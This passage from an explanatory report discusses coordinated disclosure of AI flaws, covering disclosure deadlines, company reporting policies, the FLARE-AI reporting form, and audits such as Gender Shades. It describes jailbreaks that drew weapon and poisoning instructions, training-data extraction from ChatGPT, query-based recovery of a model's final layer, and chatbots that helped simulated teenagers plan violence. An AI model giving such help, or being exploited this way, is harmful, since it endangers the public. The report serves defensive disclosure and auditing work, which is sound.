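Project Zero therefore gave companies 90 days, after which it published the details even if there was no fix. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 flaws on these terms and published only 95 of them before they were fixed. One company began to respond 40% faster. This suggests that deadlines work, although Project Zero compiled the figures itself and had no comparison group. It also acknowledges that some companies prioritized the flaws it reported over those reported without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying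 fixes for flaws that other people reported.

Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which applied until November 2026, a company that fixed a flaw within 90 days got 30 more days for customers to install the fix before Project Zero published the details. If attackers were already using the flaw, the company had 7 days instead of 90.

These periods are now shrinking. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days and will cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It says language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and turn a newly released fix into an attack almost at once. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports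 sent from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default. The Anthropic and OpenAI policies cover flaws the companies find in other people's software, so they don't bind an outsider who finds a flaw in Claude or ChatGPT.

In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that with shorter deadlines, the people who maintain software will eventually "burn out and give up". There is some evidence for this concern. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629, about 12%, though it may have reported some of the others very recently.

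### Why AI flaws fit the custom badly

A programmer can often fix a software bug by correcting a few lines of code, but a chatbot's bad answer comes from its training, so there may be no faulty line to correct. The developer can train the model further or add a filter, but either may stop the reported examples and miss similar ones. It is also unclear when such a flaw is fixed. If the medicines chatbot from the invented example began omitting the pregnancy referral in 3% of Tagalog replies instead of 29%, the company might consider the flaw fixed, while the pharmacist might not.

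A company can change a hosted chatbot for every customer overnight, so it doesn't need an extra month for people to install an update. But if the developer has let people download the model, it can't recall the copies, and delaying publication won't protect the people who use them.

A jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards) often works on several companies' models, so a team that tells only one company leaves the others exposed. But Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with third parties, even affected ones, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. That policy makes sense when a single company can produce the fix. If a jailbreak works on five chatbots, all five companies have to act, so the team should tell them on the same day and give them the same deadline.

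Many AI flaws concern a product's output rather than its security, so a security department may reply that a missing referral is not a vulnerability and take no further action. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a process for such cases. The developer would first document the model's intended uses as a standard for judging flaws, and the scope could later expand to include common uses the developer had not foreseen. An independent panel would settle disputes. The panel is the most valuable part of the proposal, because without one the company decides whether its own product has a flaw. Participants at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference tried a version of this process.

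### The leak of ChatGPT's training data

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) followed the 90-day custom in reporting that ChatGPT could reveal text from its training data, which OpenAI keeps secret and which may include private information. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 examples, word for word, with $200 of queries. To check that ChatGPT had not invented the text, they looked for matches in nine terabytes of material from public collections.

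| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The team discovers the flaw | 0 |
| Early August | Other people independently notice the same odd behaviour, and at least one posts about it on Twitter | About 25 |
| 30 August | The team reports the flaw to OpenAI | 50 |
| Late November | The team publishes, having allowed OpenAI 90 days | About 140 |

The 90 days began only when the team reported the flaw, 50 days after discovering it. The team did not realise at first that the strange output was training data, and it may have spent some of those 50 days finding out. A team that is still unsure what it has found can send a preliminary report so that the developer can start investigating.

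The people who noticed the behaviour in August hadn't recognised the training data either, but an attacker might have. Waiting until November therefore kept only the explanation private, since the behaviour was already known. This is a small example of the problem that has led Project Zero and Anthropic to shorten their deadlines.

The team also told the developers of the other models in its study. It did not need to coordinate a joint fix for the ChatGPT flaw, because its method had not worked on any other commercial model it tried. By November the researchers considered it safe to publish. But blocking one way of extracting memorised text doesn't remove the text from the model, so the problem may remain after a disclosure period ends.

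### Will anyone accept the report?

OpenAI was easy to identify as the company to contact, and a leak of training data is recognisably a security problem. For many other flaws, it is harder to know where to send a report. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Shayne Longpre says researchers usually either email the developer discreetly and never hear of the flaw again, or shame the company on social media.

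*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative in which researchers use a standard flaw report, developers accept reports about more than security, and the field builds shared arrangements for passing reports on. Its 34 authors come from computer security, AI, law and policy.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes that a report identify the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. If the flaw is a kind of bad answer, the report would also include how often that answer appears. An AI Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to everyone who might need to act, from the suppliers of training data to the makers of apps, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the waiting period and handle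 requests for more time. A centre like this would address the problem of shared flaws, but its collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

#### What 264 companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh measured how far companies were from this ideal in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). They took 264 AI companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug-bounty platforms and through search engines.

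They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and most of the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that supply models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel.

The researchers then counted how often the policies that mentioned AI put each type of flaw in or out of scope. The table gives some of the results.

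| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Planting instructions that the AI follows (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers (hallucinations) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and most companies don't mention these flaws either way. A company with no rule on AI flaws may still accept a report, and the coding company Cursor, which has no such rule, has fixed some. Still, it is fairly clear that companies are much more interested in hearing about flaws that expose data or let somebody steal a model than about what the model says.

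Some of the companies' reasons are good. Google notes in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who attempts it, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI considers such problems unsuitable for a bounty because nobody can fix them directly. A company could also receive thousands of reports about variations on one weakness it already knows about. This is a reason not to pay for every report, but it doesn't justify giving researchers nowhere to send them.

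Of the 33 companies that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less. The pharmacist wants the company to read the report and would probably do without the reward, so money isn't the main obstacle for a university team.

#### Policies, incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 incidents from a public database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. Academic papers had much the same emphasis as the policies, with more than half concerning technical attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data or copying the model.

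This comparison is less reliable than the count of policies. The database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot's racist remark than a security hole that a company quietly fixes. The papers came from four security conferences, which favour technical attacks. The study therefore doesn't show that academics as a whole neglect harmful content. Its findings do mean that someone who discovers the kind of problem common in the incident database will usually find no policy that covers it.

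The policies also tended to come later than the research. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copied a model, but no company in the sample said it would accept reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The first policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's, which excluded the company's AI product from its bounty in 2018. Piao and colleagues add that companies may have dealt with these flaws earlier under their general rules or through internal testing.

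#### The price of using a bounty

A team that finds a reporting channel should read the terms before submitting anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both used bounties that required a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms barred participants from revealing flaws without its consent, even after the flaws were resolved. A university team that signs such an agreement gives up control over publication and may not be free to warn another company whose product has the same flaw.

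Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is much better for researchers. It pays nothing, but it requires no such agreement, and participants can tell other affected companies and publish once they have coordinated the timing. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly forced the suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 over its hacking abilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect the two programmes differ because of this outside pressure rather than the seriousness of the risk.

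Other developers may not respond to a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for building a chemical weapon. He used the address the company had given for reports about its models, and received only an automatic reply. One unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats reports in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have a stake in the subject, since Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers.

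### One report instead of a dozen

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of what the 2025 proposal described. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and had security researchers use early versions to report flaws they had really found. They identified five problems:

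- **Finding the right channel.** Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms, or which one applied to their flaw. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
- **Knowing what is in scope.** Some systems accepted only incidents and others only vulnerabilities, and they classified harms in incompatible ways.
- **Asking for useful information.** One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most asked for the name of the model but not for details such as how the tester reached it. Only two asked whether the flaw was already public, which the recipients considered essential for deciding what to handle first.
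- **Passing reports on.** There was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect them.
- **Handling illegal material.** Only one system gave guidance on images of child sexual abuse, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence.

FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the user to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Researchers wanted a short form and companies wanted detail, so the form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory.

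The researcher can then download the finished report or choose recipients from a list that includes developers, security agencies and databases. The report's format lets recipients' computers sort it automatically. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which reduces the risk of creating a central store of reports about unfixed flaws.

The consultation also changed how the form measures harm. Academics pointed out that a chatbot's flattery may do little harm to any one user but a good deal across society, so the form now has separate questions about harm to individuals and harm to society.

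FLARE-AI is only partly in use. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it on 1 July as a public demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). FLARE-AI can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has helped companies coordinate software fixes since 1988. Its staff can review a report, identify other products with the same flaw and arrange disclosure with the companies involved (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). This is close to the coordination centre that Longpre and his co-authors wanted in 2025.

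However, developers can still ignore the reports they receive, and there is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. For now, a sensible team would use the form to write its report, then contact each developer directly and record the date.

### Does publishing the details help attackers?

Project Zero argues that publishing an occasional unfixed flaw gives attackers little help. Its reports usually describe only one part of a working attack, and someone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have built a working attack without the report. A fix also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline, which leaves attackers little time.

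Neither point applies well to jailbreaks. The wording of a request may be the entire attack, and anyone can paste it into a chatbot. The developer may never have a complete fix. The case for holding back details is therefore stronger for a dangerous jailbreak than for most software bugs. It is very weak for flaws like the missing referral, because criminals gain nothing from learning that a chatbot's Tagalog answers leave out the advice to see a doctor.

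But secrecy removes pressure on the developer. Piao and colleagues note that when Boucher's team told several companies that their commercial language products shared a weakness, the team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix it at the time. A company that knows when a paper will appear has a reason to act before then.

Secrecy also prevents replication. If every team withheld its prompts, as GAO did, readers would have to choose whether to trust the researchers or the company.

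A team can keep most of the benefits of publication without printing the attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that non-disclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or had reasonable time to do so. An academic paper could likewise give the products and dates, the number of attempts, the failure rate and the grading rules, but leave out the wording that worked. The researchers could let another university repeat the test under a written agreement. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld file, so that they could later prove they had not altered it.

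A second team's confirmation is weaker evidence than data anyone can examine. Withholding the details isn't perfectly safe either, because a skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct a technique from a general description. The researchers should ask a security specialist to try this before they publish. Withholding details is worth the loss of openness for a jailbreak that could help somebody kill people, but it has no benefit when the finding is that a product gives bad medical advice.

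### A worked decision

Suppose the pharmacist's team finishes testing the medicines chatbot on 1 March with two findings. The chatbot omits the pregnancy referral in 29% of its Tagalog replies, and a jailbreak makes it explain how to poison someone. The same jailbreak also works on two other companies' chatbots. The team should report the two findings separately because they need different treatment.

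| | Missing referral | Poisoning jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell on 1 March | The chatbot company and the supplier of its model | The same two, plus the developers of the other chatbots |
| What to tell them | All 400 questions and replies, the grades, the version and the planned publication dates | The exact wording, enough replies to prove the flaw, the versions and the planned publication date |
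| What to publish early | A warning to users on 8 March | A notice that the team has reported a flaw, with the date and deadline |
| Full paper | 31 March, after 30 days | 30 May, after 90 days |
| What to hold back | A few unpublished questions for a retest | The wording and the dangerous replies, even after 30 May |

The team publishes the referral result early because customers are already at risk and can protect themselves as soon as they know. In software security, a company gets 7 days before a flaw is made public if attackers are already using it, and the same period seems reasonable here. A week gives the company time to point out a mistake in the test or add a standing notice telling pregnant customers to see a doctor. The warning should be in Tagalog as well as English, and should tell customers to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking the medicine. If the team learns that a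 customer has already been harmed, it should not wait the full week.

The notice about the jailbreak follows a practice that Willis (2025) announced for Project Zero. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the names of the company and product, the date of the report, and the deadline, but no technical detail. Attackers learn almost nothing from this, since they already assume chatbots have weaknesses, but the company finds it harder to ignore the report.

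The 90-day wait for the jailbreak is a judgement, and somebody could reasonably argue for 30. Three developers need time to change their safeguards and check that the changes don't block legitimate questions about poisons, such as those from a parent whose child has swallowed something. But someone else may find the same jailbreak before then. Because the team will never print the wording, waiting longer mainly delays public pressure, and publishing sooner adds only a little danger.

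The team also needs to decide in advance what would change the dates. If a company hasn't answered by 16 March, the team could take the report to the CERT Coordination Center, since Anthropic's policy is also to wait 15 days before turning to an outside coordinator. If a developer is close to a fix on 30 May and names a date, the team could allow it another 14 days. If the chatbot company replies that the missing referral is out of scope, there is no fix to wait for and the team can publish at once, as Project Zero does when a company declines to fix a bug.

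The team should be more careful with the jailbreak in that situation, because it remains dangerous if the company refuses to fix it. The team should then publish the failure rate and the company's answer, but still withhold the wording. If criminals began using the jailbreak before 30 May, the team should immediately alert the developers and the police and publish a general warning. It should leave the wording out of that warning, because printing it would only give it to criminals who didn't yet have it.

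## Do developers change their products after publication?

Suppose the pharmacist's team repeats its test six months after publishing and finds that the medicines chatbot now omits the pregnancy referral in 10% of Tagalog replies, down from 29%. The team can't be sure its paper caused the improvement, because the company may have replaced its model in the meantime for other reasons, and the new one may just be better at Tagalog.

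To tell the difference, the team needs a comparison with a product that it tested at the same times but did not name. It could then calculate:

effect of being named = fall in the named product's failure rate − fall in the unnamed product's failure rate

Economists use a method called difference in differences to compare the change in a product named in a paper with the change in an unnamed rival. Suppose the named product improved by 19 percentage points. If the rival also improved by 19 points, from 31% to 12%, the paper probably had no effect. If the rival stayed at 31%, the estimated effect is the full 19 points. The method assumes that the two products would have changed by similar amounts without publication, which is more plausible for two start-ups than for a start-up and Google.

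Keeping the rival's name out of the paper also leaves its customers without a warning. That would be wrong for a flaw that could harm a pregnancy. For a less serious flaw, such as a chatbot garbling citations, a team could tell both companies privately, name one at random, and name the other a few months later.

A retest also needs fresh questions. If a product randomly fails any question 20% of the time, a team that asks 100 questions once each will get about 20 failures. If the team publishes those 20 and then asks them again, only about four will fail. The failure rate will seem to have dropped from 100% to 20% even though the product hasn't changed, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

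Even without a comparison, a change can be good evidence that a paper prompted it. Coincidence is unlikely if a developer removes the exact feature that the paper exploited, does so soon after hearing about the paper, and cites it as the reason.

### Why publishing might work

A paper could lead a company to change its product in several ways, and each would leave different traces.

| Route | How it works | What researchers would expect to see |
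|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Engineers reproduce the flaw and fix it | A fix soon after the private report, perhaps before the paper appears |
| Embarrassment | Press coverage makes it costly to do nothing | Changes at the named companies, mainly to flaws that made the news |
| Customer pressure | Buyers ask questions or move to a rival | Changes at unnamed companies as well |
| Legal exposure | The company can no longer claim it didn't know | New warnings, restrictions and documents, with or without a better model |
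| Benchmark | Engineers gain a test to train against | Large gains on the published test and smaller ones on similar tasks |

A company's public reaction is a poor guide to whether it makes changes. When BuzzFeed News tested Amazon's tool for recognising celebrities, a spokesperson called the result "a silly article". But after the reporters got in touch, Amazon made significant changes to its documentation, which now distinguishes the celebrity tool from ordinary face recognition.

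### Gender Shades

The best-measured case predates today's chatbots. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold to software developers. The products guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman.

Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) because these parliaments had many women and the two groups differ greatly in typical skin colour. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. They ran the test in April and May 2017. The table shows how often each product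 got the person's gender wrong.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Most of this did not show in the overall error rates, which were between 6% and 12%. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments could have explained part of the gap, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistently good. All three products still did worst on darker-skinned women, who accounted for all of Microsoft's errors there. Gebru worked at Microsoft's research division when the paper came out, which is a conflict of interest, though the paper's findings were unfavorable to Microsoft.

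The three companies received the paper on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. Buolamwini wanted public pressure and market competition to make the companies act, and naming several at once meant each had to worry about what the others would do. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, two weeks after the newspaper report. Microsoft took 189 days and Megvii 190.

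In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same photographs, which they had not given to any company. They added two products, one from Amazon and one from Kairos, a small company in Florida.

| Product | Named in 2018? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
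| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |

Microsoft's errors on the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the set fell from about 56 to about four, a drop too large to be explained by chance. Regression to the mean isn't a serious concern either, because the researchers chose the companies for their market importance and used the whole set of photographs both times.

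IBM's result also shows why outsiders should do the retesting. IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM counted only the answers that its product gave with at least 99% confidence. Both figures may be correct, but a customer who used every answer would have seen an error rate much closer to 17%.

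#### The missing measurement

Amazon and Kairos did about as badly in August 2018 as the named companies had done in 2017. But nobody had run the test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't use a difference-in-differences calculation to compare their improvement with that of the named companies and estimate the study's effect. If their products had been even worse in 2017, they too might have been improving quickly.

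IBM, which improved the least of the three named companies, cut its error rate by 17.7 points. To have matched that, Amazon's product would have had to start with an error rate of about 49%, when random guessing would give 50%. That seems unlikely for a commercial product, so Amazon had probably improved less than the named companies. Kairos would have had to start at about 40%, which is quite possible because it is only a little worse than IBM's starting rate.

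Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon because it was marketing its face-recognition technology to the police, and Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to the first study, which had not named it. According to SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*, a reprint of a New York Times report, the chief executive of Kairos said that Buolamwini's work had inspired a more accurate version, released in October 2018. If such reactions had already improved the unnamed companies' products by August, the comparison would understate the study's effect.

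However, IBM said it had already been working for months on reducing bias when the first study came out. The companies would also have released new versions eventually, as all software companies do. The concentration of gains among darker-skinned women is weaker evidence of a response to the study than it seems, because the products had made almost no mistakes about lighter-skinned men and so had little room to improve for them.

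IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. Those references, the timing, and Amazon's poor result make it likely that the study sped up the improvements, though no one knows by how much.

#### What Amazon said

Amazon objected strongly when the second study came out in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, called the research misleading. The researchers had tested the Rekognition function that describes a face, while the police use a separate function that matches a face to a known person. Wood also complained that the researchers had not stated the confidence level they required before counting an answer, and that they had used a version that predated major improvements Amazon made in November. Amazon's own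 test, on more than 12,000 photographs of people from six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in accuracy.

Buolamwini answered each of these points, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She argued that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that the police can use a guess about gender to narrow a search. She also said that a wrong answer can have a high confidence score. Many customers keep the default settings, she said, and some keep old versions, so she asked how many had moved to the new one. She added that Amazon hadn't published enough about its 12,000 photographs for anyone to judge the test.

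Amazon was right that a test of one function doesn't measure the accuracy of the other. Its point about confidence was weaker in practice, because although Amazon recommended that the police accept only matches with at least 99% confidence, a sheriff's office that used Rekognition told the website Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later said that it treated matches only as leads. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that 26 researchers, including a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business, sided with Buolamwini and Raji.

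The complaint about old versions matters most here. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, also made it, pointing out that vendors update their products regularly. The August result still describes what customers could buy then, but the complaint makes it harder to tell whether public pressure changed the product. Buolamwini told the Times that she had sent Amazon preliminary results in about June 2018, had heard nothing, and had found no improvement when she retested a couple of months later. Amazon then updated the product in November, two months before the paper named it. If the November version was as good as Amazon claimed, the company fixed the problem before the paper could put public pressure on it. Amazon may have been responding to the private letter, to the bad publicity its rivals had already received, or to criticism of its sales to police, or it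 may have been following its normal schedule.

#### The tasks nobody had audited

A later test did measure Amazon's progress. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested products from Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai in October 2019. No published audit had covered Clarifai before. They used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, and tested several tasks besides classifying gender. The table shows the gap in accuracy between each product's best and worst groups.

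| Company | Gap when guessing gender | Gap when guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.3 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Microsoft and Amazon had become almost perfect at classifying gender, the task for which researchers had publicly criticised them. Their results on age were very uneven, and Amazon's overall accuracy was only 58%, even though the researchers accepted any guess within eight years. The paper suggests that companies may fix only what outside researchers have publicly tested.

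Comparing two tasks within the same company is useful because it holds constant the company's money, staff and general attitude to bias. But nobody had measured the age gaps earlier, so they may have been shrinking too. Age is also harder to guess than gender, and Clarifai, which had faced no audit, had the smallest age gap of the three. Each group had only 20 people, so a product that consistently got one celebrity wrong would lose five percentage points of accuracy. Four of the six researchers worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft and Amazon. These problems can't explain a gender pattern this large, but the claim that audits caused companies to neglect other tasks remains a plausible guess.

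If the companies did concentrate on the published test, that could still have made their products better. VentureBeat carried Microsoft's account of how it had changed its training data in June 2018, and more photographs of darker-skinned women should help with any such photograph, not only those of parliamentarians. But engineers can also fit a product so closely to a test that it improves at little else. Researchers can check for this by keeping some questions secret and by testing a neighbouring task. For the medicines chatbot, the team could ask about breastfeeding as well as pregnancy. If the chatbot now refers every pregnant customer to a doctor but lets a breastfeeding mother take the same unsafe drug, the company has fixed the paper's example without fixing the wider problem.

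### One leak or all of them

Makers of generative AI can also fix the reported example without fixing its cause. OpenAI blocked the technique that researchers had used in 2023 to make ChatGPT reveal its training data, but the memorised text remained in the model.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) described two methods that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar products. A company that blocked only one method would have remained vulnerable to the other. The paper was not an independent retest of OpenAI's fix, because nine of its ten authors had also written the 2023 paper and the two papers overlap heavily.

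*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) provides better evidence that the problem had survived. The researchers ran their experiments from mid-August to mid-September 2025, nearly two years after the first paper, and concluded that copyrighted training text could still be extracted from commercial models despite their safeguards. They notified the companies and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 resisted more than most. Extracting text from it took many more attempts, about 20 times as many in one comparison, and the model eventually refused to continue, so in one example the team recovered only 4% of a book.

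The result could mean that OpenAI had learned from 2023, but it could also reflect differences in what the models had memorised or in how readily they refuse requests of any kind. Nobody had used this method on OpenAI's and its competitors' models in 2023, so, as with Amazon, there is no baseline for measuring progress.

A flaw in how a product is connected to the outside world can be much easier to fix. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an ordinary customer could copy a small part of a secret model by sending it carefully chosen queries. A language model's final layer turns its internal calculations into a score for each possible next word. For less than $20, the researchers recovered this entire layer from two of OpenAI's smaller models, Ada and Babbage. They also learned each model's width, the number of values it uses internally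 to represent each step, which was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. For under $200 they found the width of the much more popular GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they estimated that copying its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

A model may choose among 100,000 possible words, and internally it computes a list of 100,000 scores for each reply. Its final layer calculates all of these scores from a much shorter list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions, however many replies a customer collects. Once the customer has more than h lists, each further list is a combination of earlier ones, so the number of independent lists equals the width.

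The researchers told every company they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, and several that were not, since a variant might work on them. OpenAI and Google both changed their programming interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. These changes can be attributed to the disclosure without a comparison group, because the attack relied on particular interface settings that exposed unusually detailed information, and the companies added defences aimed at that attack. They could do so without retraining a model, although restricting an interface may take a useful feature away from honest customers.

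The team also had unusually good contacts for getting an answer. Nine of its 14 members worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and the rest were at universities. OpenAI approved the extraction from its models beforehand and helped confirm that it had worked. A university team without such contacts might have found the same flaw and received an automatic reply, as Barton-Cooper did from xAI.

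The two cases suggest that when a company announces a fix, it matters exactly what the company changed. Blocking one request protects only against that request, while changing an interface protects against every attack that needs the changed feature. Removing private text from the training data would protect even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. A filter that compares each reply with known training text falls in between. It works however the customer phrases the request, but it may miss a paraphrase of that text. A paper that reported only the failure rate on its original prompts couldn't show which of these fixes a company had made.

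### "We have a newer model"

In March 2026 the American broadcaster CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, released the investigation mentioned earlier, in which researchers tested ten chatbots while posing as teenagers in the United States and Ireland who were planning violence. NDTV reported that eight of the ten typically helped, with Meta AI and Perplexity doing so in nearly every scenario, and that only Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user.

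Companies replied that they had newer models. In November, GAO got much the same reply about its own test. The answer is partly reasonable, because replacing a faulty product does something for users, but a new model can bring back an old flaw as easily as remove it. The investigators also weren't sure that Claude, the chatbot that did best, would behave as well if they tested it again, because Anthropic had recently dropped a longstanding safety pledge.

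A retest of the ten chatbots would have to distinguish between three possible causes of a better score. The companies might have made their products refuse more of everything, including harmless questions. They might have trained them on the report's scenarios, in which case the chatbots would still help in a new scenario. Or the new models might be better at detecting when a conversation is becoming dangerous. Only the last would be the improvement the investigators wanted, but a test that simply replayed their old messages would show better scores in all three cases.

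A retest also needs to include Claude. If the other nine improved and Claude stayed the same, the result would be little evidence about the effect of publicity, because Claude had almost no room to improve, like the products that already made no mistakes about lighter-skinned men. Ideally, the researchers would also test chatbots the first report left out, both before and after publication. GAO's test can't substitute for a retest because its investigators didn't pose as troubled teenagers.

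The new models might have been safer than the old ones even if CNN had published nothing. Developers have their own reasons to improve safeguards, and a report that appears when a new model is almost finished can't have had much influence on it. If a company changes a model already on sale a few days after a damaging story, the story is probably the reason. Outsiders can only guess at the reason when the fix comes in the next major release. The company's records would show when engineers opened a ticket for the flaw and what they cited, but black-box testers don't see those records.

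#### Checking an announced fix

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by testing a safety feature the company has announced, because the company has said what should change and when. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT before and after that date with a total of more than 4,000 prompts, using accounts set up for the purpose. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*, published in October, the institute found significant gaps. In some serious conversations about mental health, ChatGPT did not send the alert that parents had been led to expect.

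This shows that the alerts can fail, but not how often, which is still useful for parents to know. A parent who relies on the alerts may watch a child less closely, so alerts that sometimes fail can be worse than no alerts.

Common Sense Media's "unacceptable risk" rating is less informative about whether OpenAI made the product safer, because a product can improve a great deal and still deserve that rating. If ChatGPT gave dangerous replies to 30% of prompts in July and 10% in September, Common Sense Media could still call the risk unacceptable while OpenAI reported an improvement, and both would be right. Measuring the change requires comparing failure rates for the same kinds of conversation before and after 18 August. It also requires counting false alarms, because a system that sent an alert after every conversation would miss no case that needed one.

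Even a clear improvement after 18 August would not show which critics caused it. Journalists, parents, researchers and politicians had all been pressing AI companies about teenagers, and OpenAI's product was a response to a general problem. Outsiders can test an announced fix to see whether the company kept its promise, but that is a narrower question than whether publishing research changes products.

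### When the gains reverse

Most red-team studies take one measurement, and the better ones take two. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has taken three. It scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their products, including training data, computing power and effects. The index measures openness rather than safety, but it shows what can happen when researchers keep publishing scores.

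The average score on the index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, so public scoring seemed to be working. For the second edition, the researchers asked the companies to submit reports, which the companies knew would be used to rank them. The average company disclosed information on about 17 indicators that it had not previously made public. These disclosures were a direct effect of the index and explain part of the increase. However, the two averages came from different procedures, since in 2023 the researchers had collected the information themselves.

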